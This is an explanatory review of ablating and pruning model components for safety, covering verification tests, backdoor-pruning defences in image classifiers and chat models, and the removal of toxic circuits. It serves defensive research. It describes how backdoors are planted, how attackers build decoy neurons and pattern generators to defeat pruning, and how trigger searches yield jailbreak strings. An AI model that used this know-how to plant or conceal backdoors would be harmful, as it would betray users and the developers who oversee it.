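# Disabling identified parts of an AI model for safety, and verifying the effect

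## Model components, ways to disable them, and tests of whether it worked

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many small parts, and training sets the weights that govern each part. Researchers can sometimes trace an unwanted behaviour to a few of these parts, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase or detailed knowledge of how to culture a pathogen. Developers can then disable those parts and leave the rest of the model alone. They hope this change will be smaller and better understood than one made by retraining, which can alter every weight.

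The technique, called ablation, comes from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers disable a part and measure what breaks, usually to learn what the part does, much as neurologists learned about the brain from patients with an injury to one region. A safety edit is meant to produce a lasting change in behaviour, so an experiment that shows what a part does can still be weak evidence that a dangerous behaviour is gone.

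### Parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that because layers only add to the stream, the output of any part can influence any later part.

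Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks add information to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. An MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies it by a set of output weights, and adds the result to the stream.

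A "component" is any part of a model that developers can switch off separately. There is no single correct list of a model's components. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) note that the same transformer can count as a set of attention blocks, heads, or individual weights, depending on how finely the researcher divides it. Finer divisions can leave far more components to search. The five small language models that Li and Subramani examined had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

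Developers can also cut a single connection between two components. When they ablate a whole head, every later component receives the changed output, and side effects can spread through all of them. Cutting one connection changes the input of one component and leaves the head's output intact for the others. This takes more computation and is harder to implement, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

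Some targets are not confined to a single head or neuron. A concept may correspond to a direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular combination of its numbers that many components write to and many read from. A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations using a few active features out of many.

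Adapters and modules differ from all of these because developers put them there on purpose, so nobody has to search for them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model. Developers train only these weights and leave the original ones unchanged, so detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly. A module is a larger block that developers set aside during training to hold a certain kind of knowledge. Whether training confined the behaviour to the adapter or module remains an open question.

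### Quarantine, run-time ablation and deletion

After choosing a component, developers must decide whether to disable it reversibly or permanently. They can quarantine it, keeping it in the model but blocking its influence, so that they can study it or switch it on again. They usually do this with run-time ablation, in which extra code overwrites the component's output each time the model runs and leaves the stored weights unchanged. To delete the component permanently, they change the stored weights.

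Some edits give identical outputs whether developers make them at run time or in the stored weights. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, shows this for removing a direction from a component's output. Suppose the component multiplies a vector h by a weight matrix W, and developers want to remove the part of the output that lies along a unit vector v. At run time, they can compute Wh − vvᵀWh. Permanently replacing W with W − vvᵀW gives the same output with no added memory or running time.

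The two methods are equivalent only in their outputs. Anyone who has the original weights can undo the run-time change by leaving out its code, but an edit to the weights can't be turned off this way. The difference matters a lot for a company that publishes its weights and little for one that only serves its model over the internet.

Shah and colleagues warn that ablation is not removal, because setting weights or activations to zero leaves the rest of the network computing as before, but with inputs of a kind it did not receive in training. A network that had never contained the component would have developed differently. The choice of what value to put in the component's place therefore affects every later measurement.

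### What to put in the component's place

Write a(t) for the value of a component when the model reads a text t. The common replacements are these:

- Zero ablation replaces a(t) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces a(t) with E[a(T)], the average value over a reference set of texts T.
- Resample ablation replaces a(t) with a(t′), the value on another text t′ drawn at random from the reference set.
- Projection removes a direction from a vector x in the residual stream: x′ = x − (v·x)v, where v has length one and v·x measures how far x extends along v.

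For example, a neuron with an average activation of 3 and an output weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the residual stream on average. Zero ablation removes this contribution, which shifts the stream by −1.5 on average. Mean ablation replaces it with a constant 1.5, so the average shift is zero.

The effects on individual texts are more informative. Suppose that the neuron's activation is 5 on half of the texts and 1 on the other half, so that it adds 2.5 or 0.5 respectively. Zero ablation produces shifts of −2.5 and −0.5. Mean ablation produces shifts of −1 and +1, which remove only the difference between the two kinds of text. That difference was all the information the neuron carried. Under resample ablation, half the draws happen to return the right value, and the other half produce shifts of −2 or +2. The average squared shift is 3.25 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resample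 ablation.

Projection behaves like zero ablation along one direction. For example, if x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·x = 2 and x′ = (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of zero along v. If the stream normally has a positive average along v, projection sets that component to zero for every input instead of keeping it near the average, just as zero ablation did with the neuron. Developers can avoid this by adding the average back, using x′ = x − (v·x − m)v, where m is the mean of v·x.

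Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two sources of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the present input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value carries false information, so later components process the text as though it were different text, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In the example above, the −1.5 is entirely spoofing, because a constant offset removes no information. Zero is not a special value inside a network, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation.

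Resampling has the advantage of always inserting a value that the component did produce, whereas the average of two real activations may be a value it never produces. One draw is not very informative, though. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers have to average the effects of many draws, which is quite different from inserting one average replacement. This need for repeated draws makes resampling mainly a diagnostic tool. Developers can build a zero or a mean into the stored weights (the mean becomes a constant term), but a fresh random draw needs code that runs every time the model runs.

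Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the reference set. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling that connection changed nothing, but zeroing it destroyed information the model needed. In safety work, if a developer computes the mean over harmful requests only, any signal that all those requests share remains in the mean. The component then keeps supplying that signal after ablation, even on harmless inputs. Any report of the result should therefore state which reference set was used.

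### How much damage each method does

Li and Janson measured the differences on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They also tested optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's predictions. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so any extra harm from another method of complete replacement must be spoofing. For the median head or MLP block, the optimal constant did only 11.1% of the harm that zero ablation did, 17.7% of the harm from resampling and 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation. Most of the harm from zero ablation on this task was therefore spoofing rather than the loss of the component's information. Zero ablation did the most harm, followed by resampling and then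 mean ablation, as the squared shifts in the neuron example would predict.

Other comparisons found a much smaller difference between zero and mean ablation. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama disabled a random half of the neurons inside the attention heads of four models. Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact, 49.7% after mean ablation and 48.0% after zero ablation. Resampling lowered its accuracy to between 17.9% and 27.0%. The replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than drawing from ordinary text, so these results probably overstate the damage that resampling normally does. Most of the attention neurons had activations centred on zero, and zero and mean ablation are the same when the average is zero. Whole heads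 and MLP blocks don't necessarily have activations that average zero, which may be why Li and Janson saw a larger difference.

Different ablation methods often lead to the same conclusion about which components matter more. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B as important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them cut performance by 40.6%, and mean ablation cut it by 36.3%, with overlapping margins of error. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tried zero, mean and counterfactual ablation (which takes the replacement from a matched alternative input) on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In every domain tested, all three methods reduced accuracy more when applied to the domain's own neurons than to those of other domains.

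Absolute figures depend on the ablation method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to shrink a model by keeping only the components a task needs; with zero ablation, the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance. Miller and colleagues retested a published circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, for the Mary-and-John sentences. The original study had ablated everything outside the circuit and found that 87% of the model's preference for the right name survived. When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead of whole components, and otherwise kept to the circuit's specification, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the reduced model favoured the right name more strongly than the full one. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. A safety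 claim that rests on a percentage without stating the ablation method is therefore hard to interpret.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

When developers ablate a component and an unsafe behaviour declines, they may want to draw any of four conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The component contributes to the behaviour | Random-component control |
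| The behaviour has stopped on the tested inputs | Rates before and after on the forget set, read beside retain-set scores |
| The behaviour has stopped on untested inputs | Held-out inputs, including kinds that played no part in finding the component |
| The underlying capability is gone | Relearning test, compared with a data-filtered model |

**Contribution.** Any large enough injury to a network will lower its scores. A random-component control measures how much of the fall is of this general kind: researchers ablate the same number of randomly chosen components and compare. Li and Subramani match their random set to the chosen one in the mix of heads and MLP blocks as well as in number. They then compute

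necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after chosen ablation) ÷ accuracy of the intact model.

A clearly positive value means that the effect depends on which components were chosen, not just how many. The five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass this test easily, since ablating five random heads cut the mathematics score by only 6.0%. The random results had a spread of 5.8 points, so one random draw is not enough.

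A component can beat the random control without being specific to the behaviour. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to judging claims about circuits, compares this to a power cut that stops a factory even though the power line is not part of any one manufacturing process. Li and Subramani located circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, and tested how ablating each circuit affected the other tasks. When circuits were made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit (5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits). Most of these circuits had nonetheless beaten the random control. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons turned up from one example of a task to the next.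 The better control for a safety edit is therefore to ablate components that matter for some unrelated task, as well as random ones.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tighten the control in another way. Ablating a block changes the stream by some vector. They shuffled that vector's entries, which kept its length but removed any relation to what the block had computed, and applied the result at the same place. On 50,000 images, the real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage to the smallest MambaVision image classifier, with a difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points when averaged over blocks. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect when what a block computes matters. Ablating a single MambaVision block does little damage, which leaves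 little room for a difference. The method would carry over to language models, but the figures do not, because all of these models classify images.

A component may matter even if ablating it has little effect, because other components may compensate without any retraining, which researchers call self-repair. When this happens, ablating one component at a time understates what a group does. In MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type reduced performance by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the reductions from removing each block separately.

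**Tested inputs.** The forget set is the data on which the edited model should do badly or stop misbehaving. The retain set is the data on which it should do as well as before. The names come from unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge, but any safety edit needs both sets. Without a retain set, a broken model can look safe, since a model that produces gibberish gives no bad advice. Unintended changes of this sort are called collateral damage. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, the forget set is mathematics problems, and the retain-set result is the 1.0% fall on general tasks. A retain set can only reveal damage to what it tests, so a score on general knowledge would not show that a model had stopped warning users about drug interactions.

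**Untested inputs.** Researchers use examples to find a component, and an edit can fit those examples too closely. Li and Subramani guard against this by finding circuits on 1,000 examples and measuring the effect on 200 others. This is the minimum check, because both sets come from the same source. A behaviour may survive in another language, in a longer conversation or behind a trigger nobody tried, so a safety test should hold out whole kinds of input as well as individual prompts. Averages can hide failures even within one kind of input. Miller and colleagues found that the Mary-and-John circuit matched the full model on average but was far off on many individual sentences. No finite number of clean results can rule out a rare failure.

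**Capability.** A model can stop displaying a skill while keeping the weights that support it, and ordinary prompting may not reveal whether those weights remain. The relearning test checks for them by briefly training the edited model on a small amount of relevant data (fine-tuning) and measuring how fast the behaviour or knowledge returns. This training also gives the network a chance to adjust around the missing part. Ablation alone does not, because it is instantaneous, as *The Neuroscience Lens* notes.

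If an edited model quickly regains a skill during fine-tuning, the skill may have survived the edit, or the fine-tuning data may have taught it. The best available way to tell is to compare the edited model with a data-filtered model, which developers train from scratch without the unwanted data and then give the same fine-tuning. If the edited model recovers the skill much faster than the data-filtered model learns it, the edited model had kept something that the data-filtered model never acquired. This comparison is expensive because it requires training a second model, and developers will rarely have one for the largest models.

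### An invented example

In a fictional example, a coding model sometimes writes programs with security holes. Its developers identify twelve attention heads that seem responsible and apply mean ablation to them. They then test the model on a forget set of requests that tend to produce insecure code and a retain set of ordinary programming problems. They repeat the test ten times, each time ablating twelve randomly chosen heads instead.

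| Condition | Insecure code on the forget set | Score on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 40% | 71 |
| Twelve chosen heads ablated | 8% | 68 |
| Twelve random heads ablated, average of ten draws | 31% | 70 |

The first two rows show that disabling the chosen heads lowered the score by 32 points. Disabling twelve random heads lowered it by 9, so the other 23 points are due to the choice of heads. In the form that Li and Subramani use, necessity is (31 − 8) ÷ 40, or about 0.58. The retain score fell by 3 points, 1 of which would also have been lost with random heads, so the model can still write programs.

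If the control had come out at 10% instead of 31%, with the rates before and after the edit unchanged, necessity would have been (10 − 8) ÷ 40 = 0.05. It would then look as though almost any disturbance to the model reduces insecure code. The model would still write less of it on these prompts, but the developers would have no grounds for thinking they had found its source, and less reason to expect the improvement to hold elsewhere.

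In the example with the 31% control, the developers next test the edited model on requests in languages they had not used when looking for the heads. It writes insecure code 17% of the time, against 39% for the unedited model, so the edit carries over in part. They then fine-tune the edited model on fifty insecure programs, and its rate of insecure code on the forget set rises from 8% to 36%. The same fine-tuning raises the rate from 2% to 11% in a data-filtered model, which was trained without insecure code. Fifty programs were too few to teach the habit to a model that lacked it, so most of what the edited model recovered must have still been in its weights.

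## Pruning the neurons that carry a planted backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or a sticker on a road sign. Backdoors are an unusually clean test case for disabling components because researchers who plant one know its trigger. They can add the trigger to any input and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works. Triggered inputs serve as the forget set and ordinary inputs as the retain set, on which researchers measure clean accuracy. They can also train the same network on unpoisoned data to get the data-filtered model that studies of other behaviours usually lack.

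### Removing dormant neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and receives one with a hidden backdoor. They reproduced three such attacks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recogniser labelled each spoken digit as the next digit up if the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign detector misclassified any sign with a Post-it note on it.

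Triggered inputs activated neurons that were nearly silent on clean inputs. This suggested a way to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that detect local patterns in the input.
2. Delete neurons in order, starting with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy after each deletion, and stop when it has fallen by a set amount.

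The first neurons pruned were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect. Next came neurons that responded only to triggered inputs, and then those the network needed to process clean inputs. Attack success stayed high until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, then dropped sharply. When the researchers stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

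An attacker who expects this defence can defeat it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, pruned its dormant neurons, and trained the backdoor into the neurons that remained. They then restored the pruned neurons and lowered their biases to keep them silent. A defender who deletes the most dormant neurons then removes only these decoys. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time pruning affected the backdoor. In the speech recogniser, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

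The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which the defender fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. When a backdoor shares its neurons with ordinary behaviour, this training changes those neurons and disrupts the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone is a poor defence against the original attack, because it hardly changes neurons that are inactive on the training data. Pruning deletes those neurons, so each stage makes up for the other's weakness.

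| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original attack | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

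The figures are attack success rates. Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points and sometimes rose. Fine-tuning alone was enough for the face recogniser, but pruning made a large difference for the speech model. The traffic-sign attack remained fairly successful, partly because any wrong label counted as a success. Liu and colleagues offered no guarantee against a cleverer attacker, who might find starting weights from which fine-tuning on clean data never removes the backdoor.

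### Finding neurons by their sensitivity

Liu and colleagues applied a rule of thumb, dormancy, to one layer. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used a different test and applied it to every layer. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, searching for the combination of δ and ξ values between −ε and ε that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors under these changes than normal networks did. In most of those errors, the network predicted the attacker's chosen label, even though no image contained the trigger.

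Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron has an output near zero on clean images, and a small increase in its weights or bias can switch it on. They used this sensitivity to decide what to prune. Each neuron gets a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and an optimiser picks the masks that minimise

α L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b),

where L is the network's error on clean images and the maximum is over all permitted δ and ξ. The first term rewards accuracy after masking. The second rewards accuracy under the worst perturbation, so neurons that cause errors when perturbed tend to end up with low masks. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, and deleted every neuron whose mask fell below 0.2.

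They tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The network has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks. Before pruning, six attacks succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time. After pruning, five succeeded less than 1% of the time and the sixth 4%, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 points. After Fine-Pruning with the same 500 images, an attack whose trigger was noise blended over the whole picture still succeeded 65% of the time.

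When Wu and Wang left out the perturbation term, deleting more than 5% of the neurons still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell much further. The term therefore helps separate the backdoor neurons from those the network needs.

### Backdoors that return after slight retraining

A success rate below 1% shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still retain what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) checked this with a relearning test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took backdoored image classifiers, applied five published defences including Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and retrained the resulting networks for five passes over 1,000 images. Between one and ten of those images contained the trigger. They gave the same retraining to a network that had never had a backdoor.

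| Attack on ResNet-18 | Triggered images used | Success after pruning | Success after retraining | Never-backdoored network after the same retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 5 | 4.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Noise blended over the image | 1 | 0.3% | 54.9% | 8.1% |
| Pattern that differs from image to image | 10 | 0.4% | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 2 | 0.9% | 97.9% | 1.3% |

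Retraining on one triggered image restored the blended-noise attack to more than half its strength. The last column shows that the retraining did not teach the backdoor from scratch. Min and colleagues had to choose the number of triggered images carefully for this comparison to work, because ten images with the checkerboard patch would have planted the backdoor in a clean network too. The other four defences, which retrain the weights instead of pruning neurons, did no better on ResNet-18.

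These results also overstate how well pruning would work in practice. Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the one with the best mix of low attack success and high clean accuracy. A real defender without the trigger could not measure attack success, and so could not choose the threshold this way.

Fine-tuning the backdoored network on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels did keep attack success below 5% after the same retraining. To see why, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁, using (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁. For the ordinary defences, attack success passed 20% once the backdoored network made up more than about half of the mixture. For the network trained on correctly labelled triggers, it stayed near zero until the backdoored share exceeded 80%. The ordinary defences had only moved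 the network to a nearby set of weights where the attack happened to fail.

Min and colleagues then designed a defence that pushes the weights further away, using an estimate of the trigger instead of the real one. On ResNet-18, it held average attack success to 4.6% after retraining and reduced clean accuracy by about two points. However, it can change every weight in the network, so it loses the appeal of pruning, which makes only a small, local edit.

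An attacker can exploit the leftover backdoor without retraining the model. The researchers trained a small generator to add a faint pattern to each triggered image, imitating the effect of retraining. This raised attack success by an average of 66 points without changing the repaired network's weights. However, building the generator required a copy of that network, and patterns made for one defence worked only 32% of the time against the others.

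### From classifiers to chat models

Early work on language models also dealt with classifiers, mostly BERT, which reads a whole text and assigns it a label. In some attention heads of a backdoored BERT, the token used for classification attends mostly to the trigger. *PURE*, a defence from 2024, prunes these heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a second sign of a backdoor, in which several heads develop nearly identical attention patterns when the trigger is present.

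Pruning attention heads whose attention drifts to the trigger confirms that they contribute to the attack, but they may not account for all of it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that classify film reviews. Removing the most influential group, heads that normally attend to separator tokens, raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22.29%. The paper presents the pruning as a test of what the heads do and explicitly not as a defence.

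A backdoor in a chat model can affect a whole answer instead of one label. The usual test attack makes a model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains the trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted four such backdoors in each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tried to disable them in two stages.

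The researchers first searched for strings that act like the trigger. The search started from three exclamation marks and swapped tokens until the model's outputs on harmful prompts resembled its outputs on harmless ones. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and bore little relation to the planted triggers, but worked about as well. The researchers then compared each MLP neuron's average activation with and without these strings. They selected the neurons whose activation changed sign or rose by more than preset amounts, which made up about 0.1% of the total, and multiplied the associated weights by a small damping factor.

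On 712 harmful prompts not used to choose the neurons, average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9% for the strings found by the search, and to 2.5% for the original triggers. With *PURE*, which was designed for classifiers, attack success was 31.8%. In Llama-2-70B-chat, a much larger model, the new method reduced attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions.

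Ordinary safety fine-tuning was competitive with pruning on three of the five models, where it left attack success rates between 1.2% and 3.1%. On the two Llama models, more than half of attacks still succeeded after fine-tuning. Pruning's advantage was therefore that it worked more consistently across models.

The selected neurons also support the model's general performance, which collapsed when Li and colleagues effectively deleted them by reducing the damping factor towards zero. Li and colleagues list a factor of 0.01 in their table of settings but recommend 0.1 in their discussion, so it is unclear how close the main results came to full deletion. Their main evaluation also lacks a relearning test. Given the results on image classifiers, low attack success alone is weak evidence that these backdoors are gone.

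The neurons that a backdoor uses may overlap with those that make a model refuse harmful requests. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a language model's activations, and that this direction correlates with the ones behind refusal. Projecting it out therefore makes the model less safe on ordinary harmful requests. For example, suppose the backdoor direction v and the refusal direction r both have length one and v·r = 0.5. Projecting v out of a signal along r leaves r − 0.5v, whose component along r is 0.75, so the edit removes a quarter of the refusal signal. The researchers' method edits the weights layer by layer while preserving whatever lies along the refusal directions. Across two model families and six attacks, the attacks succeeded less often with this method than with the others they tested, and the models lost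 little capability or safety. The researchers recommend targeted edits like this when the defender has information about the trigger.

### When the defender does not know the trigger

A company that downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor, let alone what the trigger is, so it cannot measure attack success before or after an edit. Every success rate above comes from someone who knew the backdoor. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a defender cannot tell how many neurons to prune because she doesn't know the backdoor.

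A defender who doesn't know the trigger can prune until clean accuracy starts to fall. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of removing attention heads on this basis, without the trigger or a clean reference model. Ranking heads by gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, but two other methods worked better against triggers based on writing style. The defender would therefore not know which method to choose.

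A defender who sees only clean accuracy can even choose the worse defence. Wu and Wang varied the number of steps their method takes to search for the worst perturbation. With one step, pruning reduced the blended-noise attack's success rate to 0.46% and left clean accuracy at 93.44%. With ten steps, the attack still worked 31.34% of the time, but clean accuracy was higher, at 94.28%. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a familiar backdoor of their own, tune the method on it, and then apply the method to the suspect model. This is sensible if the attacker's backdoor behaves like the practice one, but the decoy neurons in *Fine-Pruning* show that an attacker can make it behave differently.

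A defender could also search for the trigger. Li and colleagues say their defender doesn't know it, but their search keeps a candidate string only if it achieves at least 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which such a defender wouldn't know. The defender would have to pick a fixed cut-off instead, and the reported results don't show how well that would work.

It is also unclear what a search of this kind finds. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test defenders who know which behaviour they fear but not its trigger. Gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger, but they did find general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. The gibberish that Li and colleagues found may be jailbreaks of this kind.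 Their edit disabled the original triggers, so it was useful either way, but it may have worked by strengthening refusal in general. Running the same search and edit on a model without a backdoor would help settle this, as would checking whether the edited models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Hughes and colleagues had more success testing strings one by one. They tried some 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. A real search might not include the trigger, and if triggers were three tokens long, the same vocabulary would give nearly 14 trillion candidates. One of their backdoors had no fixed wording and instead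 made the model negative whenever a prompt concerned a particular person.

Recovering the exact trigger may not always be necessary, because some backdoors respond to more than their intended trigger. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "BadMagic" in Llama-2-7B-chat. The full trigger succeeded on 70% of prompts, and the fragment "gic" alone succeeded on 32%. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on phrases that refer to Joe Biden and found that the names of other American presidents also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time.

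The researchers also tried pruning without trying to find the trigger, on the theory that a backdoor occupies fewer components than general ability and should break first. For backdoors that suppress refusals, removing half of the attention heads lowered average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept only about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For backdoors that make the model's tone strongly negative, attack success fell from 46% to 26%, with a similar loss in MMLU score. When the researchers pruned 90% of the model, attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores dropped to the level of guessing. Another language model judged the tone and may have misread the output of such badly damaged models, but these figures don't support the idea that the backdoor breaks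 first.

Even a failed search can give a defender a reason not to deploy a model. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak with almost any string, and that others scored unusually high or low on a test of truthfulness. These signs don't show which neurons to prune.

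## Cutting connections and attention heads in language models

Language models learn most unwanted behaviour from their training data, without anyone planting it or giving it a trigger. For example, a model trained on web pages learns to write insults because web pages contain them. To disable such a behaviour, developers have to collect examples of it and search for the components that contribute to it.

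### Twelve cuts to reduce toxic text

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, disabled parts of GPT-2-small to reduce toxic text. To limit side effects, they cut connections instead of whole components. They divided the model into 158 nodes (the input, the output, and every attention head and MLP block) with 11,611 connections between them.

There are far too many combinations of cuts to try one by one, so the researchers trained a mask. Each connection from a node A to a node B gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and B receives

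w·v + (1 − w)·μ,

where v is A's real output and μ is its replacement. In one version the replacement was zero, and in another it was A's average output. At w = 1 the connection is intact, at w = 0.5 B reads a value halfway between the two, and at w = 0 the connection is cut. All weights start at 1. An optimiser then adjusts them to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α·L(toxic text) + λ·R.

L is the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly, so the first two terms reward good prediction of ordinary text and bad prediction of toxic text. R is a penalty on the number of cuts. Its coefficient λ grows during training, so effective cuts are found first and unnecessary ones are undone later. At the end, the researchers rounded every mask weight to 0 or 1.

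The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The toxic text came from comments on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board that Google's Perspective tool had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. To test the model, the researchers gave it new toxic prompts and scored its completions with a different classifier, Detoxify.

They compared the cuts with three ways of changing the weights. Joint fine-tuning minimises the first two terms of the formula above. Gradient ascent trains the model only to predict toxic text badly. In task arithmetic, developers fine-tune a copy of the model to be more toxic and then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original.

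| Model | Toxicity of completions | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections set to their mean | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
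| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The 12 cuts lowered toxicity by 40% on the worst prompts, meaning those on which the unedited model's completions scored above 0.9. The edited model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Task arithmetic did slightly worse on every measure in the table.

Joint fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic completions, but it damaged the model's ability to continue normally after a toxic passage. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 4.6 is equivalent to choosing at random among about 100 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.4 to choosing among about 1,600. Incoherent text also scores low for toxicity, so part of the apparent improvement may come from damage to the model. This is clearest for gradient ascent, which ruined the model's performance on all text.

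Li and colleagues suggest why a mask might do less damage. OpenWebText contains some toxic passages, so the formula trains the model to predict those well and the 4chan comments badly. A network with over a hundred million adjustable weights can do both by memorising the specific 4chan comments. A mask with 11,611 switches has much less room to memorise, so it has to rely on whatever specialised pathways the model already contains.

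The cuts were much less effective by the researchers' own definition of removal, which requires the edited model to predict the unwanted text badly. With 12 cuts, the loss on toxic text rose only from 4.954 to 5.027. With 84 cuts it fell to 4.895, so that model predicted toxic text slightly better than before. The edited models write fewer insults, but they can still predict toxic text about as well as the original model. Li and colleagues did not run a relearning test or compare their cuts with random ones, although 12 random cuts out of a possible 11,611 would probably have done very little.

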